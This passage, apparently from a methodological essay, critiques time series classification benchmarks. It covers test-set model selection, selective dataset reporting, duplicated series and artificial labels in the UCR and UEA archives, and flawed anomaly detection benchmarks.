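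Another set of scores suggests that the window matters. *ROCKET* (Dempster, Petitjean and Webb, 2019) lists the archive's own 1-NN DTW results for the 15 reformatted datasets. These average 73.3%, against 66.5% for the full-window baseline. The 6.8-point gap is about half of HIVE-COTE 2's 14.3-point lead on the same datasets, but differences in padding and data splits also contribute to it, so it doesn't measure the effect of the window alone.

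Weak baselines had misled the field before. Bagnall and colleagues found that most papers quoted a 17.9% error for 1-NN DTW on the Coffee dataset and easily beat it. That figure came from unnormalised data, in which the series had not been rescaled to the same mean and spread. On normalised data, 1-NN DTW makes no errors.

### Counting the errors that remain

The size of the loss also depends on how one measures a gain. Relative error reduction is the share of the older method's errors that the newer one removes:

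$$\frac{\text{old error}-\text{new error}}{\text{old error}}.$$

On the 112 older datasets, HIVE-COTE 2 lowers the baseline's error from 24.4% to 10.9%, a reduction of 55%. On the 30 newer datasets, it lowers the error from 30.1% to 18.2%, a reduction of 39%, or 43% without the converted datasets. Compared with Proximity Forest, the reduction is 33% on the older datasets and 11% on the newer ones, or 15% without the converted datasets.

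The newer datasets are harder for both methods, so an equal gain in percentage points removes a smaller share of the errors. If we apply $\Phi^{-1}$ to the averages, following the simple model of skill and difficulty, the gain over 1-NN DTW also falls, from 0.54 to 0.39, or to 0.44 without the converted datasets. This calculation is rough because the model describes a single test, not an average over many.

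But relative error reduction can exaggerate the loss when some errors cannot be removed. In SharePriceIncrease, the task is to predict from 60 days of prices whether a company's share price will jump after its earnings report. All nine methods score between 62% and 69%, and there may be little more to learn from the prices. Datasets like this add errors to both methods being compared, which makes any improvement look proportionally smaller.

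### What 30 datasets can resolve

HIVE-COTE 2's lead over 1-NN DTW ranges from −6 to +35 points across datasets. Treating the 30 datasets as a random sample gives a 95% interval of 7.7 to 16.2 points for the average lead. The old lead of 13.5 points is well within this interval, so the data are compatible with no inflation and also with the lead having shrunk by several points. The lead is clearly real, since HIVE-COTE 2 wins on 26 of the 30 datasets.

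The interval for the lead over Proximity Forest is 0.0 to 4.5 points, which excludes the old value of 5.4. Without the converted datasets, it is 0.9 to 5.4, so the old value is at the upper limit. These intervals are too narrow because the datasets are not independent. For example, the three GestureMidAir sets record the same gestures along different axes, and together they account for more than a quarter of HIVE-COTE 2's total lead over 1-NN DTW.

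Middlehurst and colleagues compared the finalists with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between two methods across datasets by size. On the 112 datasets, HIVE-COTE 2 was significantly more accurate than every finalist except MultiROCKET-Hydra. It beat Proximity Forest on 95 datasets and lost on 13. On the newer datasets, it beat Proximity Forest on 18 and lost on 12, and the difference was no longer significant ($p=0.09$, before any correction for multiple tests). There, HIVE-COTE 2 was still significantly more accurate than only one finalist, WEASEL 2.0.

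A smaller sample makes significance harder to reach, so the loss of significance alone is weak evidence of inflation. The fall in the win rate against Proximity Forest, from 85% to 60%, is more informative. The paper's abstract states that MultiROCKET-Hydra and HIVE-COTE 2 perform significantly better than other approaches on both the current and the new problems. On the 30 new datasets alone, however, the paper's tests put RDST, QUANT and FreshPRINCE in the same top group as these two. The two are significantly better than the other six only when all 142 datasets are combined. The paper's conclusion is more careful and gives sample size, the nature of the data and "some embedded bias in algorithm design" as possible explanations.

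### Is the progress an illusion?

Middlehurst and colleagues published the peer reviews with their paper. One reviewer asked why researchers with a practical problem nearly always use a simple nearest-neighbour method if the newer classifiers are so much better. The reviewer suggested that the progress might be "mostly an illusion caused by overfitting on UCR data", that the archive might be a poor proxy for real problems, or that practitioners might not know how to use the better methods.

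Bagnall replied that "the pattern of performance is the same on the new data". He argued that it is hard to overfit such a large and varied collection if the test series are not used in training. He added that only nine of 19 classifiers beat 1-NN DTW in the first bake-off, compared with all but two of the 40 in the second. Middlehurst blamed the gap between research and practice mainly on visibility and usability, and Schäfer said that people outside the field use whatever the standard software libraries contain.

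The reviewer was not satisfied, and replied in the second round that researchers endlessly refine complicated methods, but 1-NN can also be refined, for example by using several neighbours or smoothing the data. The reviewer also wrote "Perhaps they stick to what works" about practitioners who keep to familiar methods.

Overfitting cannot explain most of the progress over plain 1-NN DTW. HIVE-COTE 2 keeps 88% of its lead over 1-NN DTW on the 30 newer datasets, and all of it once the four converted datasets are removed. On the 11 wholly new datasets, it keeps 96%. Overfitting is a more plausible explanation for most of HIVE-COTE 2's lead over Proximity Forest, since 58% of that lead disappears on the 30 newer datasets. The share lost falls to about 42% without the converted datasets, and the change in the kind of data could account for some of that loss.

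Bagnall's reply is right about the top and bottom of the table but wrong about the middle. The same two methods lead on both collections, and 1-NN DTW has the lowest average on both. However, the correlation between the finalists' ranks on the old and newer datasets is only 0.55, where 1 would mean an identical order. In his argument about overfitting, Bagnall also overlooks adaptive reuse, which can happen without training on test series.

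The reviewer's point about polishing also has some merit. The earlier statement that 1-NN DTW is hard to beat referred to a version with a tuned window, but the second bake-off used an untuned one, so the numbers of classifiers that beat the baseline in the two bake-offs are not directly comparable. The reviewer also suggests that the archive is a poor proxy for real problems, and Swelam and colleagues similarly criticize its artificial tasks. This is harder to test by comparing old and newer datasets, because half of the newer ones come from the same archive.

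### A holdout of whole datasets

A designer can also reserve some datasets from the start, as Dempster and colleagues did with ROCKET, the ancestor of MultiROCKET-Hydra. ROCKET applies 10,000 random kernels to every series and records two numbers for each kernel, its strongest match and the proportion of positions where its output is positive. A linear classifier then learns from these 20,000 numbers. The kernel weights are random, but the designer still has to choose their distribution and the kernels' lengths and spacings.

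To avoid fitting these choices to the whole archive, Dempster and colleagues developed ROCKET on 40 datasets chosen at random from the 85 then in it. They tested it on the other 45 and gave separate rankings in an appendix. ROCKET ranked first across all 85 datasets. On the 45 holdout datasets, TS-CHIEF ranked higher, but not significantly.

Their published scores allow a comparison in percentage points:

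| ROCKET's average lead over | 40 development datasets | 45 holdout datasets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| the original HIVE-COTE | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| TS-CHIEF | 1.0 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Proximity Forest | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

All three differences are in the direction that tuning would produce, but they are small. The largest has a 95% margin of error of about ±2.4 points. Choosing the datasets at random has an advantage over comparing with newer data, because the two groups then differ in kind only by chance.

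The rival methods' designers, by contrast, could use scores from all 85 datasets. This puts ROCKET at a disadvantage on the holdout, so the differences in the table may overstate the effect of its own tuning. ROCKET also built on the success of convolutional neural networks for time series, which researchers had established on the same archive. A holdout like this can detect overfitting during one method's development, but the ideas the designers started with may already fit the holdout.

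Dempster and colleagues also tested the finished ROCKET method on the 43 datasets added to the archive in 2018. ROCKET beat the archive's 1-NN DTW scores on all but four. Its average was 84.9%, compared with 73.1% for 1-NN DTW. Two datasets of pig blood pressure account for about 30% of this 11.8-point lead. On PigCVP, ROCKET scored 93% and 1-NN DTW 16%. Without those two datasets, the lead is 8.7 points.

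### Resampling as a check

Most time series papers use only the archive's official train/test split of each dataset. Gay and Lemaire (2019), in *Should we Reload Time Series Classification Performance Evaluation?*, argue that this makes many comparisons unreliable. The official training set of DiatomSizeReduction has 16 series, only one of them from the first class, while its test set has 306 series, 33 of them from that class. A different split could easily change which method performs best.

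Splitting the datasets into new training and test sets shows how much a result depends on the official split. On the official splits of the 85 datasets, ROCKET leads Proximity Forest by 3.2 points. *Bake off redux* uses 30 random splits of each of the 112 datasets and reports a lead of 3.1 points, so there is no sign that the official test sets happened to favour ROCKET over Proximity Forest. Against TS-CHIEF, however, ROCKET goes from 0.4 points ahead on the official splits to 1.0 behind on the random ones. The new splits may not be the only cause of this reversal, because the 112 datasets include 27 that are not among the 85.

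Gay and Lemaire point out that the first bake-off's resampling keeps each dataset's official training and test sizes. A dataset with 16 training series still has 16, so methods that cope well with very little data keep their advantage. In their own comparison of 11 classifiers, an ensemble called COTE had the best average rank across all 85 datasets, at 3.4, and WEASEL, the predecessor of WEASEL 2.0, came second with 3.8. On the ten datasets with at least 1,000 training series, WEASEL's average rank was 3.3 and COTE's was 4.1. The order of methods can therefore change between two collections simply because one has larger training sets.

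The official train/test splits are still widely used. *Rethinking Zero-Shot Time Series Classification* (2026) uses them by default to compare recent pretrained models on the archive's 128 datasets. Scores obtained this way can be skewed by luck in a single split and by selection based on test results.

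## Choosing models on the test data in time series papers

Researchers who train a neural network have to decide which checkpoint to score and which settings to use, such as the width of the network. Jung and Kim (2026), in *MambaSL*, based both decisions on official test scores in a large comparison on the 30 UEA datasets. Their procedure for one dataset has four steps:

1. Pick a setting and train on the whole official training set for up to 100 epochs, or passes over the data.
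2. Score the model on the official test set during training, keep the checkpoint with the best score, and stop early if ten epochs bring no improvement.
3. Repeat this for 240 settings.
4. Report the best test accuracy of all.

They did this separately for every dataset and averaged the 30 winning scores. A single model can therefore get up to 24,000 test scores on one dataset, although neighbouring checkpoints are so similar that these amount to far fewer independent tries.

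Jung and Kim introduced MambaSL, a small network that reads a series step by step and keeps a running summary of it. They applied the same rule to the rival deep models and published their code and training logs. The rule was already the default in TSLib, a code library that many groups share, and they acknowledge that other researchers had previously reported it as a data leak.

### Eight points on the UEA archive

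*RTSM* shows how much this rule affects reported accuracy. It introduces a network of the same name, which refines its representation of a series by applying one small module 48 times. The paper reports results under Jung and Kim's protocol and under a second that uses a fifth of each official training set as validation data for choosing settings and checkpoints. The table gives average accuracy on the 30 datasets for six of the 17 deep models.

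| Model | Test set used for selection | Validation data used for selection | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTSM | 80.8% | 72.8% | 8.0 |
| MambaSL | 79.8% | 71.2% | 8.6 |
| TSCMamba | 78.4% | 71.1% | 7.3 |
| ModernTCN | 76.9% | 66.6% | 10.4 |
| TimesNet | 76.9% | 69.2% | 7.7 |
| DLinear | 68.2% | 63.5% | 4.7 |

RTSM's lead over MambaSL grew from 1.0 to 1.6 points after the change. But neither lead is statistically significant (one-sided $p=0.36$ and $p=0.24$), and both come from a single random seed, the number that fixes a network's random starting point. MambaSL's lead over TSCMamba, the runner-up in Jung and Kim's comparison, shrank from 1.4 points to 0.1. ModernTCN and TimesNet tied under the first protocol, but TimesNet was 2.6 points ahead under the second. So when every model is evaluated the same way, most of the excess cancels in a comparison, but the rest can still be as large as the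 leads reported in papers.

Jung and Kim tried fewer settings for DLinear, a simple linear model, than for most other models. It has only one setting to tune, and they tried 15 values of it, compared with more than 200 combinations for most of the others. With fewer tries, the best score owes less to luck, and DLinear's drop is the smallest in the table. MambaSL's lead over DLinear fell from 11.6 points to 7.7. The smaller search may not explain all of this, because a linear model may also suffer less from a smaller training set.

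### How much of the drop is luck

The drop of about eight points does not measure inflation alone, because the second protocol also trains on only 80% of the training data. Its validation sets are also often tiny. AtrialFibrillation, a set of heart recordings, has 15 training series, which leaves three for validation. Validation accuracy can then take only four values, so many settings tie and the choice between them is close to arbitrary. Selecting on the larger test set sometimes finds a setting that really is better, and that part of the gain would carry over to new data.

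On AtrialFibrillation itself, luck can explain nearly all of the results. The test set also has 15 series, in three classes. The 16 deep models compared with RTSM average 66.7% accuracy when selection uses the test set and 31.7% when it uses validation data, which is no better than guessing. One of them, ETSformer, falls from 12 correct series to 3. If 250 people guessed the labels at random, the best of them would typically get about 69% right.

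A few such series can decide a ranking. Jung and Kim found that a simpler version of MambaSL, with a fixed width for its first filter, had a higher average than the version they proposed. They traced this mainly to AtrialFibrillation and StandWalkJump, which also has 15 test series. The simpler version got three more series right on AtrialFibrillation and one more on StandWalkJump. Those four series raised its 30-dataset average by 0.9 points, nearly as much as RTSM's lead over MambaSL.

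MambaSL's average drop between the two protocols is 2.0 points on the seven datasets with more than 1,000 test series and 10.6 points on the other 23. Luck would produce this pattern, but so would the loss of training data, because those seven datasets also have large training sets.

A rerun by Jung and Kim separates some of the causes. They retrained MambaSL on the full training sets but kept the checkpoint with the lowest training loss, a measure of error on the training series, so test scores no longer determined when to stop. The settings still came from the search on test scores. They then repeated the training twice more and published the average of the three runs, from which readers can calculate the average of the two new ones.

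| How MambaSL's scores arose | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Test scores determine settings and checkpoint | 79.8% |
| Test scores determine settings, training loss determines checkpoint | 76.8% |
| The same, average of two new runs | 74.3% |
| Validation data determine both, 80% of the training data | 71.2% |

The new checkpoint rule lowers accuracy by 3.0 points, but luck doesn't explain all of the drop. On LSST, an astronomy dataset, accuracy fell from 45.6% to 25.2%. LSST has 2,466 test series, far too many for chance to move the score by 20 points. Selecting on validation data gave about 41%, even with less training data, so the lowest training loss was a bad guide to when to stop. Without LSST, the drop is 2.4 points.

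The next drop, from 76.8% to 74.3%, is easier to interpret because only the randomness in training changed, while the settings, data and checkpoint rule stayed the same. The new runs scored lower on 27 of the 30 datasets and higher on only one. If the first run had been typical, the new runs would have scored higher about as often as lower. The first run scored better because the settings had been chosen for their results with its random seed.

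At least 2.5 points of MambaSL's 79.8% are therefore probably luck. The full drop of 8.6 points is best read as an upper limit, since it includes the effects of training on less data and of choosing with very small validation sets. Choosing settings on validation data and then retraining on the whole training set could narrow this range.

The number of settings searched also affects the score. MambaSL has three on/off switches that control whether parts of the network adapt to the input, which gives eight versions. Jung and Kim searched 30 settings per dataset with the switches fixed in the standard position and reached 77.1%. They searched 240 settings across all eight versions and reached 79.8%, which they took as support for the switches. But they also reached 79.3% with the switches fixed, by varying two ordinary features of the network to widen the search to 270 settings. About five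 sixths of the gain therefore didn't require the switches, and the remaining difference was not significant. Some of the gain from a wider search is real improvement from tuning, but the test scores can't show how much, because they were also used to choose the settings.

### Rivals with fixed settings

Selection on the test set distorts a comparison most when only one side does it. Jung and Kim also ran HIVE-COTE 2, MultiROCKET-Hydra and Hydra, a relative of ROCKET in which random kernels compete for the best match. These methods use one default setting for every dataset and have no checkpoints to choose from. But Jung and Kim ran each method three times and reported the best run, which is also a form of selection. For HIVE-COTE 2, the best run averages 76.9% and the mean of the three runs is 73.8%, so choosing among three runs added 3.1 points.

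| MambaSL's lead over | Checkpoint by test score, rivals' best run | Checkpoint by training loss, rivals' best run | Checkpoint by training loss, mean of three runs for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIVE-COTE 2 | 3.0 | −0.1 | 1.4 |
| Hydra | 2.7 | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| MultiROCKET-Hydra | 3.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

MambaSL leads all three rivals by about 3 points when its checkpoint is chosen using test scores, and is level with them otherwise. The last column is the fairest of the three because it uses every method's average run. In that column, MambaSL is ahead of two rivals and level with MultiROCKET-Hydra, but it still has an advantage because its settings were chosen for each dataset by a search on the test scores. None of its leads in the last two columns is statistically significant.

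*RTSM* leaves these methods out of its validation comparison, though they would have been the most informative rivals. Under the first protocol, RTSM beats the best run of MultiROCKET-Hydra by 4.5 points. With selection on validation data, RTSM scores 72.8%, which is 2.4 points below MultiROCKET-Hydra's three-run mean of 75.2% and also below the means of HIVE-COTE 2 and Hydra. This does not prove that RTSM is worse, because it had only 80% of the training set and the older methods had all of it. But the only evidence that RTSM beats them comes from scores that its developers selected on the test set.

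### When a rerun falls short of the published score

A published score can differ from a later rerun for reasons other than model selection on the test data. Jung and Kim cite a re-evaluation in which two deep models, TS2Vec and GPT4TS, lost more than 9 points on average. In their table, the average score of GPT4TS, which adapts the language model GPT-2 to time series, fell from 74.0% to 64.4% on ten datasets. Two datasets account for 72% of that loss. The rerun scored 3.8% on Handwriting, which has 26 classes, the same as random guessing. It scored 36.6% on Heartbeat, which has two classes, worse than random guessing. These look like failed training runs. The average loss on the other eight datasets is 3.3 points, which could reflect selection on the test data in the original or just different training.

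Rehman and Mondal (2026), in *SEA-Net*, found a similar gap with MILLET, a neural classifier that also marks which time points led to its prediction. MILLET's published average on 85 UCR datasets is 84.5%, but Rehman and Mondal got 82.7% when they reran the released code. MILLET's developers did not answer their question about the difference. The rerun used only about a quarter of the original 1,500 epochs. On WebTraffic, an artificial dataset with 500 test series, the shorter training gave 88.8% and the full training gave 91.8%, against a published 92.4%. Training length explains all but 0.6 points of that gap, or three test series, and may well explain the gap on the UCR datasets. Neither result is evidence that MILLET's developers selected on test data.

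### Choosing which datasets to report

Researchers can also select among datasets after seeing the results. Dau and colleagues showed how far this can go with a deliberately worthless method. They took the nearest-neighbour classifier with Euclidean distance and threw away the first quarter of every series before measuring the distance:

$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_{i\ge m/4}(a_i-b_i)^2}.$$

They then wrote a mock report on this "novel" distance, with true results from 20 UCR datasets. The distance has a lower error than the baseline on all 20, by 2.7 points on average. On CBF, an artificial dataset, the error falls from 14.8% to 8.0%. Some gains are tiny in absolute terms. The 5-point gain on BirdChicken comes from classifying one more of its 20 test series correctly.

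If a win means reducing error by at least one percentage point, the method wins on 19 of the 85 datasets then in the archive and loses or draws on the other 66. One of the 20 reported gains, 0.8 points on Strawberry, is too small to count. The losses are also larger than the wins, reaching 23 points on MedicalImages. The mock report gives a false impression only because it leaves out 65 datasets. Nobody tuned anything on the test data, and every number in the report is correct.

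Dau and colleagues don't accuse anyone of doing this on purpose, and they point out that an outsider cannot tell a fair subset from a biased one. They report that from about 2006 to 2011, researchers had to promise informally, before downloading the archive, that they would test on every dataset. Some then used only a few, and the curators suspect that some of these researchers didn't cite the archive because they wanted to avoid drawing attention to the broken promise.

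Testing on a subset of the datasets can change the result even when nobody picked the subset to favour a method. Many recent papers use the same ten of the 30 UEA datasets. Under Jung and Kim's protocol, MambaSL is 0.2 points ahead of RTSM on these ten, while RTSM is 1.0 point ahead on all 30. Hydra trails MambaSL by 0.5 points on the ten and by 2.7 on all 30.

### How to spot these practices in a paper

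The clearest sign that researchers selected a model on the test split is a missing validation set. If a paper mentions early stopping or a "best epoch" but also reports training on the full official training set, the researchers probably used the test score to choose when to stop, unless the paper names the training loss or cross-validation. A reader can settle the question by checking which file the code loads as "validation" data. Another warning sign is a list of different settings for each dataset with no explanation of how the researchers chose them.

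Results on very small datasets offer a quick check for selection on the test set. No model exceeded 47% on AtrialFibrillation in *RTSM*'s validation comparison, so a paper that reports 70% or 80% there has very likely selected on the test set. Signs of selection among runs include a random seed in the list of settings, or a "best" result without an average or a spread.

Default values chosen based on test results are much harder to detect. Dau and colleagues give the example of smoothing, which cuts the nearest-neighbour error on CBF from 14.8% to about 5.5%. A researcher who has seen this could make the right amount of smoothing the default in a new method, and nothing in the code would look wrong. The curators recommend a Texas sharpshooter plot, named after the marksman who shoots at a barn and then paints the target around the holes. For each dataset, it compares the gain predicted from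 the training data with the gain on the test set. If the test gains regularly exceed the predicted ones, the researchers may have fitted the method to the test set. The plot also shows whether anyone could have known in advance which datasets would suit the method.

When a new model beats an older one, it is worth checking that both were trained for the same number of epochs and tested with a similar number of settings. DLinear's 15 settings and MILLET's shortened training put the older model at a disadvantage, whatever data the researchers used to choose models.

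A reader can start checking for selective reporting by comparing the number of datasets a paper uses with the number in the archive. Dau and colleagues reject lack of space as an excuse for leaving datasets out, because one scatter plot can hold any number of datasets and the full results can go online. They accept reasons unrelated to accuracy. They praise one group that used only 17 datasets and explained that it had picked ones with relatively few series because its algorithm was slow.

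## What the archive's tasks ask, and what fresh data of the same kind cannot reveal

Newer datasets and clean validation sets show whether a method is as good at the archive's tasks as its published score suggests. A method can pass both checks and still be no better at the problem the data was collected to solve.

The archive has three pig datasets, in which a classifier must tell 52 pigs apart. Two of them accounted for about 30% of ROCKET's lead over 1-NN DTW on the 43 datasets added in 2018. Dau and colleagues built all three from a study of internal bleeding, which recorded the pigs' vital signs before and after an induced injury. In each dataset, the training set has two series per pig, the first 2,000 data points from before the injury and the first 2,000 from after it. The test set has the next two stretches of 2,000 points from each recording. A classifier must therefore identify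 each pig from later parts of the same recordings it was trained on. A pig has the same label before and after the injury, so a classifier can ignore the bleeding without losing accuracy.

On PigCVP, which records central venous pressure, ROCKET's 93% and 1-NN DTW's 16% reflect a real difference in skill at telling pigs apart. If someone recorded another 52 pigs and labelled them by animal, the gap would probably be similar and the inflation of progress close to zero. A vet would still not know which method is better at detecting a haemorrhage. Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the two models' scores on that original problem, with $o$ and $f$ for the old and fresh test sets as before. The gain on the old benchmark then exceeds the gain on the original problem by

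$$(o_B-o_A)-(r_B-r_A)=\big[(o_B-o_A)-(f_B-f_A)\big]+\big[(f_B-f_A)-(r_B-r_A)\big].$$

The first bracketed term is the inflation of progress. Fresh data with the same kind of label cannot measure the second term, which can be large even when the first is zero.

### The provenance audit

Swelam and colleagues looked for such mismatches in all 128 UCR datasets and put the full audit online. For each dataset, they determined what the original researchers wanted to predict, where the archive's labels came from, and whether the test series were independent of the training series. AI agents read the source publications and drafted the records, quoting the decisive passages. A second round of agents checked the quotations, and two more models derived the verdicts again. Swelam and colleagues themselves decided the cases on which the agents disagreed or were unsure.

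They judged the target artificial in 52 datasets. Five of these appear under two of the following headings:

- In 17 datasets, researchers staged or simulated the data to demonstrate a method. ShapeletSim hides one of two shapes in noise, which guarantees success for methods that search for short shapes.
- In 14, the label is the person, animal or device that produced the series. CinCECGTorso comes from a 2007 competition on locating damaged heart tissue, but the classifier must say which of four people a heart trace belongs to.
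- In 13, the label is a detail of the recording, such as its date. The two classes of ItalyPowerDemand are the cold and warm halves of the year.
- In 13, the curators replaced the original task or invented one. In HouseTwenty, the classifier must tell a whole house's power use from that of two appliances added together.

In 2018, the curators asked GunPoint's two original actors to repeat their performance, fifteen years after the first recording. No earlier method could have been adapted to the new series, but the fresh data left the task as staged as before. The curators also used the recordings to build GunPointOldVersusYoung, in which the classifier must distinguish the 2003 session from the 2018 one.

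The 30 newer datasets from the second bake-off have the same weakness. Seven of the 15 that Middlehurst and colleagues reformatted from the archive are among the 52. The four they converted from regression would probably fail the audit too, since their classes were made by manually dividing a continuous quantity into ranges.

The figure of 52 depends on a strict standard. The three AllGestureWiimote datasets count as artificial because the original researchers wanted to identify the person holding the controller, while the archive's labels are the gestures. Gesture recognition is a sensible application, and Swelam and colleagues say that a derived label does not make a task invalid. They were more lenient with four datasets of undocumented origin, which they counted as real tasks. Of the 76 datasets that pass, only 38 contain measurements over time. The other 38 are spectra, outlines of objects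 and similar sequences.

### Duplicated series and shared recordings

In 41 datasets, the test set is not independent of the training set. Seventeen of them have at least one test series identical, value for value, to a training series. In PowerCons, where the classifier must tell warm-season electricity use from cold-season use, 67 of the 180 test series match a training series exactly.

Swelam and colleagues retrained MiniRocket, a faster version of ROCKET, without the duplicates and found lower accuracy on several datasets. They also scored it separately on the duplicated test series and on the rest. The last column below combines the two.

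| Dataset | Test series also in the training set | Accuracy on those | Accuracy on the rest | Accuracy on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS-SF (UEA archive) | 79 of 173 | 100% | 68.1% | 82.7% |
| PowerCons | 67 of 180 | 100% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| Crop | 2,753 of 16,800 | 99.2% | 72.2% | 76.6% |
| Worms | 10 of 77 | 100% | 70.1% | 74.0% |
| ElectricDevices | 208 of 7,711 | 36.5% | 75.2% | 74.2% |

PowerCons has the largest share of duplicates in the UCR archive, but they barely change MiniRocket's accuracy because it classifies nearly every series correctly anyway. On Crop, duplicates raise its accuracy by 4.4 points. On ElectricDevices they lower it, because some identical series have different labels and no classifier can label them all correctly. Assuming MiniRocket would otherwise do equally well on duplicated and other series, duplicates raise its average accuracy over all 128 datasets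 by only about 0.1 points.

Test series that exactly duplicate training series also tend to hide progress. 1-NN DTW finds the duplicate at a distance of zero and copies its label, so it gets these series right as easily as any newer method. If a fraction $p$ of the test series are duplicates and both methods get them right, the measured gain is $1-p$ times the gain on the other series. On PowerCons, this cuts any gain by 37%.

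The other 24 datasets have no exact copies, but their training and test series share people, objects or recordings in a way that makes the test easier than real use. All 200 heartbeats in ECG200 come from one recording of a single patient. In Wafer, a dataset from chip manufacturing, six sensor traces of each wafer count as separate series, and every training series has another trace of the same wafer in the test set.

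The audit does not estimate how much this raises scores, but one pair of datasets gives a hint. In GesturePebbleZ1, the training and test gestures come from the same four people, in sessions a few days apart. In GesturePebbleZ2, the training gestures come from two of those people and the test gestures from the other two. Dau and colleagues expected GesturePebbleZ2 to be harder, and their baseline results confirmed it.

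The records needed for this check are missing for 65 datasets, so 41 is a minimum. Only seven datasets are known to have different relevant people or objects in the training and test sets. At most five of these seven are real tasks over time, and three of those five record the same gestures.

Random resampling can undo a clean split. The official training and test sets of EthanolLevel, a dataset for detecting fake whisky, share no bottle types, and Dau and colleagues cite it as an example of data that researchers should not merge and split again. The 30 random splits in the second bake-off ignore such groupings, which matter for five of the seven clean datasets, so they put bottles and people from the training set into the test set as well.

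### Shuffling the time points

Time series methods are supposed to exploit the order of the measurements. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2025), in *Revisit Time Series Classification Benchmark*, tested how much that order matters. They shuffled the time points with one fixed permutation $\pi$, the same for every series in a dataset. This destroys trends and peaks, but each value still lines up with the corresponding value in every other series. A nearest-neighbour classifier with Euclidean distance is completely unaffected, because

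$$\sum_i (a_{\pi(i)}-b_{\pi(i)})^2=\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2.$$

MiniRocket and the Catch22 features, by contrast, detect patterns along the series, so shuffling could greatly reduce their accuracy. But shuffling barely changed accuracy on 38 of the 112 equal-length datasets with MiniRocket and on 36 with Catch22. These methods therefore do about as well without the original order on roughly a third of the archive.

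For spectra, this is not necessarily a fault. A laboratory instrument reports each wavelength in the same position every time, so a classifier can rely on positions in real use too. But with recordings over time, someone has usually cut them into pieces, and often aligned the pieces, before the classifier receives them. Dau and colleagues relay a criticism of the Cricket datasets, in which every series is one of twelve hand signals by an umpire. The umpire makes no signal for perhaps 99% of a real game, so a working system would first have to find the signals. New recordings of signals, cut out in the same way, would not test that ability either.

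Zhang and colleagues built a modified collection, UCR Augmented, to test whether classifiers can use temporal information.

### Small training sets and the replacement archives

The median training set in the 142 datasets of the second bake-off has 217 series. Dempster, Foumani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Monash Scalable Time Series Evaluation Repository* that such small training sets favour a narrow class of methods. With little data, much of a model's error comes from variance, meaning that a slightly different training set would have produced a noticeably different model. Methods that reduce variance, for example by averaging many models or restricting a linear classifier, therefore do well. These include HIVE-COTE, Proximity Forest, RDST, WEASEL 2.0 and the ROCKET family. With much more data, variance shrinks and the bigger problem is bias, the error of a model too rigid to capture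 the true pattern.

They illustrate this with satellite data on land use in France. A one-layer network with random kernels made fewer errors when training data was scarce, and an ordinary two-layer network made fewer when it was plentiful. They compared only two models on one dataset, and they admit other factors could affect the curves. But if the argument is right, the 30 newer datasets could not have exposed the problem, because most of them are small too.

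Their own collection, MONSTER, has 29 datasets with between 10,299 and 59 million series each. They offer it as a complement to the old archives and predict that different methods will perform best on it. Even in datasets this large, closely related series can fall on both sides of a split. AudioMNIST avoids this by keeping each speaker's recordings together, but LakeIce consists of single pixels from satellite images and divides them at random, so neighbouring pixels can be separated. This is also a concern in Crop.

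Multiverse, the enlarged successor to the UEA archive, addresses a different weakness. In published results on 25 UEA datasets, the neural network ConvTran has the best average rank of the six methods compared, but it does not differ significantly from HIVE-COTE 2. Middlehurst and colleagues conclude that the old archive may be too limited to detect progress reliably, and that Multiverse's 133 problems should make real differences easier to see. However, more than 75% of those problems involve motion or biological signals. The collection also retains PEMS-SF, in which the classifier infers the day of the week from road traffic and nearly half the test series are duplicates. One addition, EyesOpenShut, consists of one-second pieces of brain recordings from a single participant.

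### The case for the old archive

Dau and colleagues accept the complaint about poor provenance, writing "mea culpa". The archive began as a small project for Keogh's laboratory, and they did not expect it to become so important. They used the data they could get. They could produce many datasets of outlines with a cheap scanner or camera, but they had no brain scanner and lacked the expertise to design a task for one. Few researchers offered data, and only a small share of those they asked were willing to give any. Since 2018 they have required a detailed description or a citable paper for each new dataset.

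The stronger defence of a shared archive is that research without one was worse, both before 2002 and later. Middlehurst and colleagues report that in the 2010s, papers on multivariate series often used a few datasets chosen for no clear reason. In 2016 Bagnall and colleagues credited the UCR archive with raising standards. By then most papers tested on more than forty datasets and released their code, which Bagnall's team considered better than the norm in machine learning. Even a flawed shared archive at least makes it harder to pick only the datasets on which a method wins.

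Bagnall and colleagues also reject the objection that many of the series are not measured over time. They care that the order may contain useful information, whatever it represents. This answer is reasonable for outlines and spectra in general, but the permutation test weakens it for the third of the archive where the order makes almost no difference.

Swelam and colleagues agree that the archive is still a reasonable tool for comparing algorithms, but they object to treating the average score as a measure of readiness for real use. They did not re-rank the leading methods on the 38 real tasks over time. Doing so would show whether the artificial tasks change the order of methods or only the meaning of the scores.

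### Why old faults last

Reuse makes faults harder to remove because every correction invalidates comparisons with earlier results. When the archive grew in 2015, the curators accidentally swapped the training and test sets of fourteen datasets, and they swapped them back in 2018. Scores on those datasets from the years between are not comparable with later ones.

Reuse can also reward methods that exploit a fault in the data. Bagnall and colleagues found that a formatting error in ECG200 allowed every series to be classified perfectly from the sum of its squared values. A method that used this sum would score well for reasons unrelated to the heart, and other researchers might copy it. The method would also score well on new heartbeats formatted with the same error, so testing on them would not reveal the fault.

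Keogh's criticism of benchmarks for anomaly detection, where the task is to find unusual moments in a long series, is harsher. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) argue that much of the field's apparent progress may be an illusion. They solved 316 of the 367 series (86%) in a popular collection from Yahoo with a single line of code. For more than half of the collection, that line only had to flag any jump between neighbouring values that exceeded a fixed threshold. The result shows that many of these problems are easy, but 86% is not the accuracy of a working detector, because Wu and Keogh chose the constants for each series by searching for values that gave the right answer.

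Wrong labels are a more serious problem for comparisons between methods. A widely used series of New York taxi demand has five labelled anomalies, including Christmas and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that equally deserved a label, such as Independence Day. A detector that found only those seven would have scored zero. They recommend abandoning four of the most popular collections because repairing them years after their creation is almost certainly impossible, in their view. In their replacement archive, each test series has a single anomaly and a documented origin. In one case, they confirmed an odd pulse reading with a heart trace recorded at the same time.

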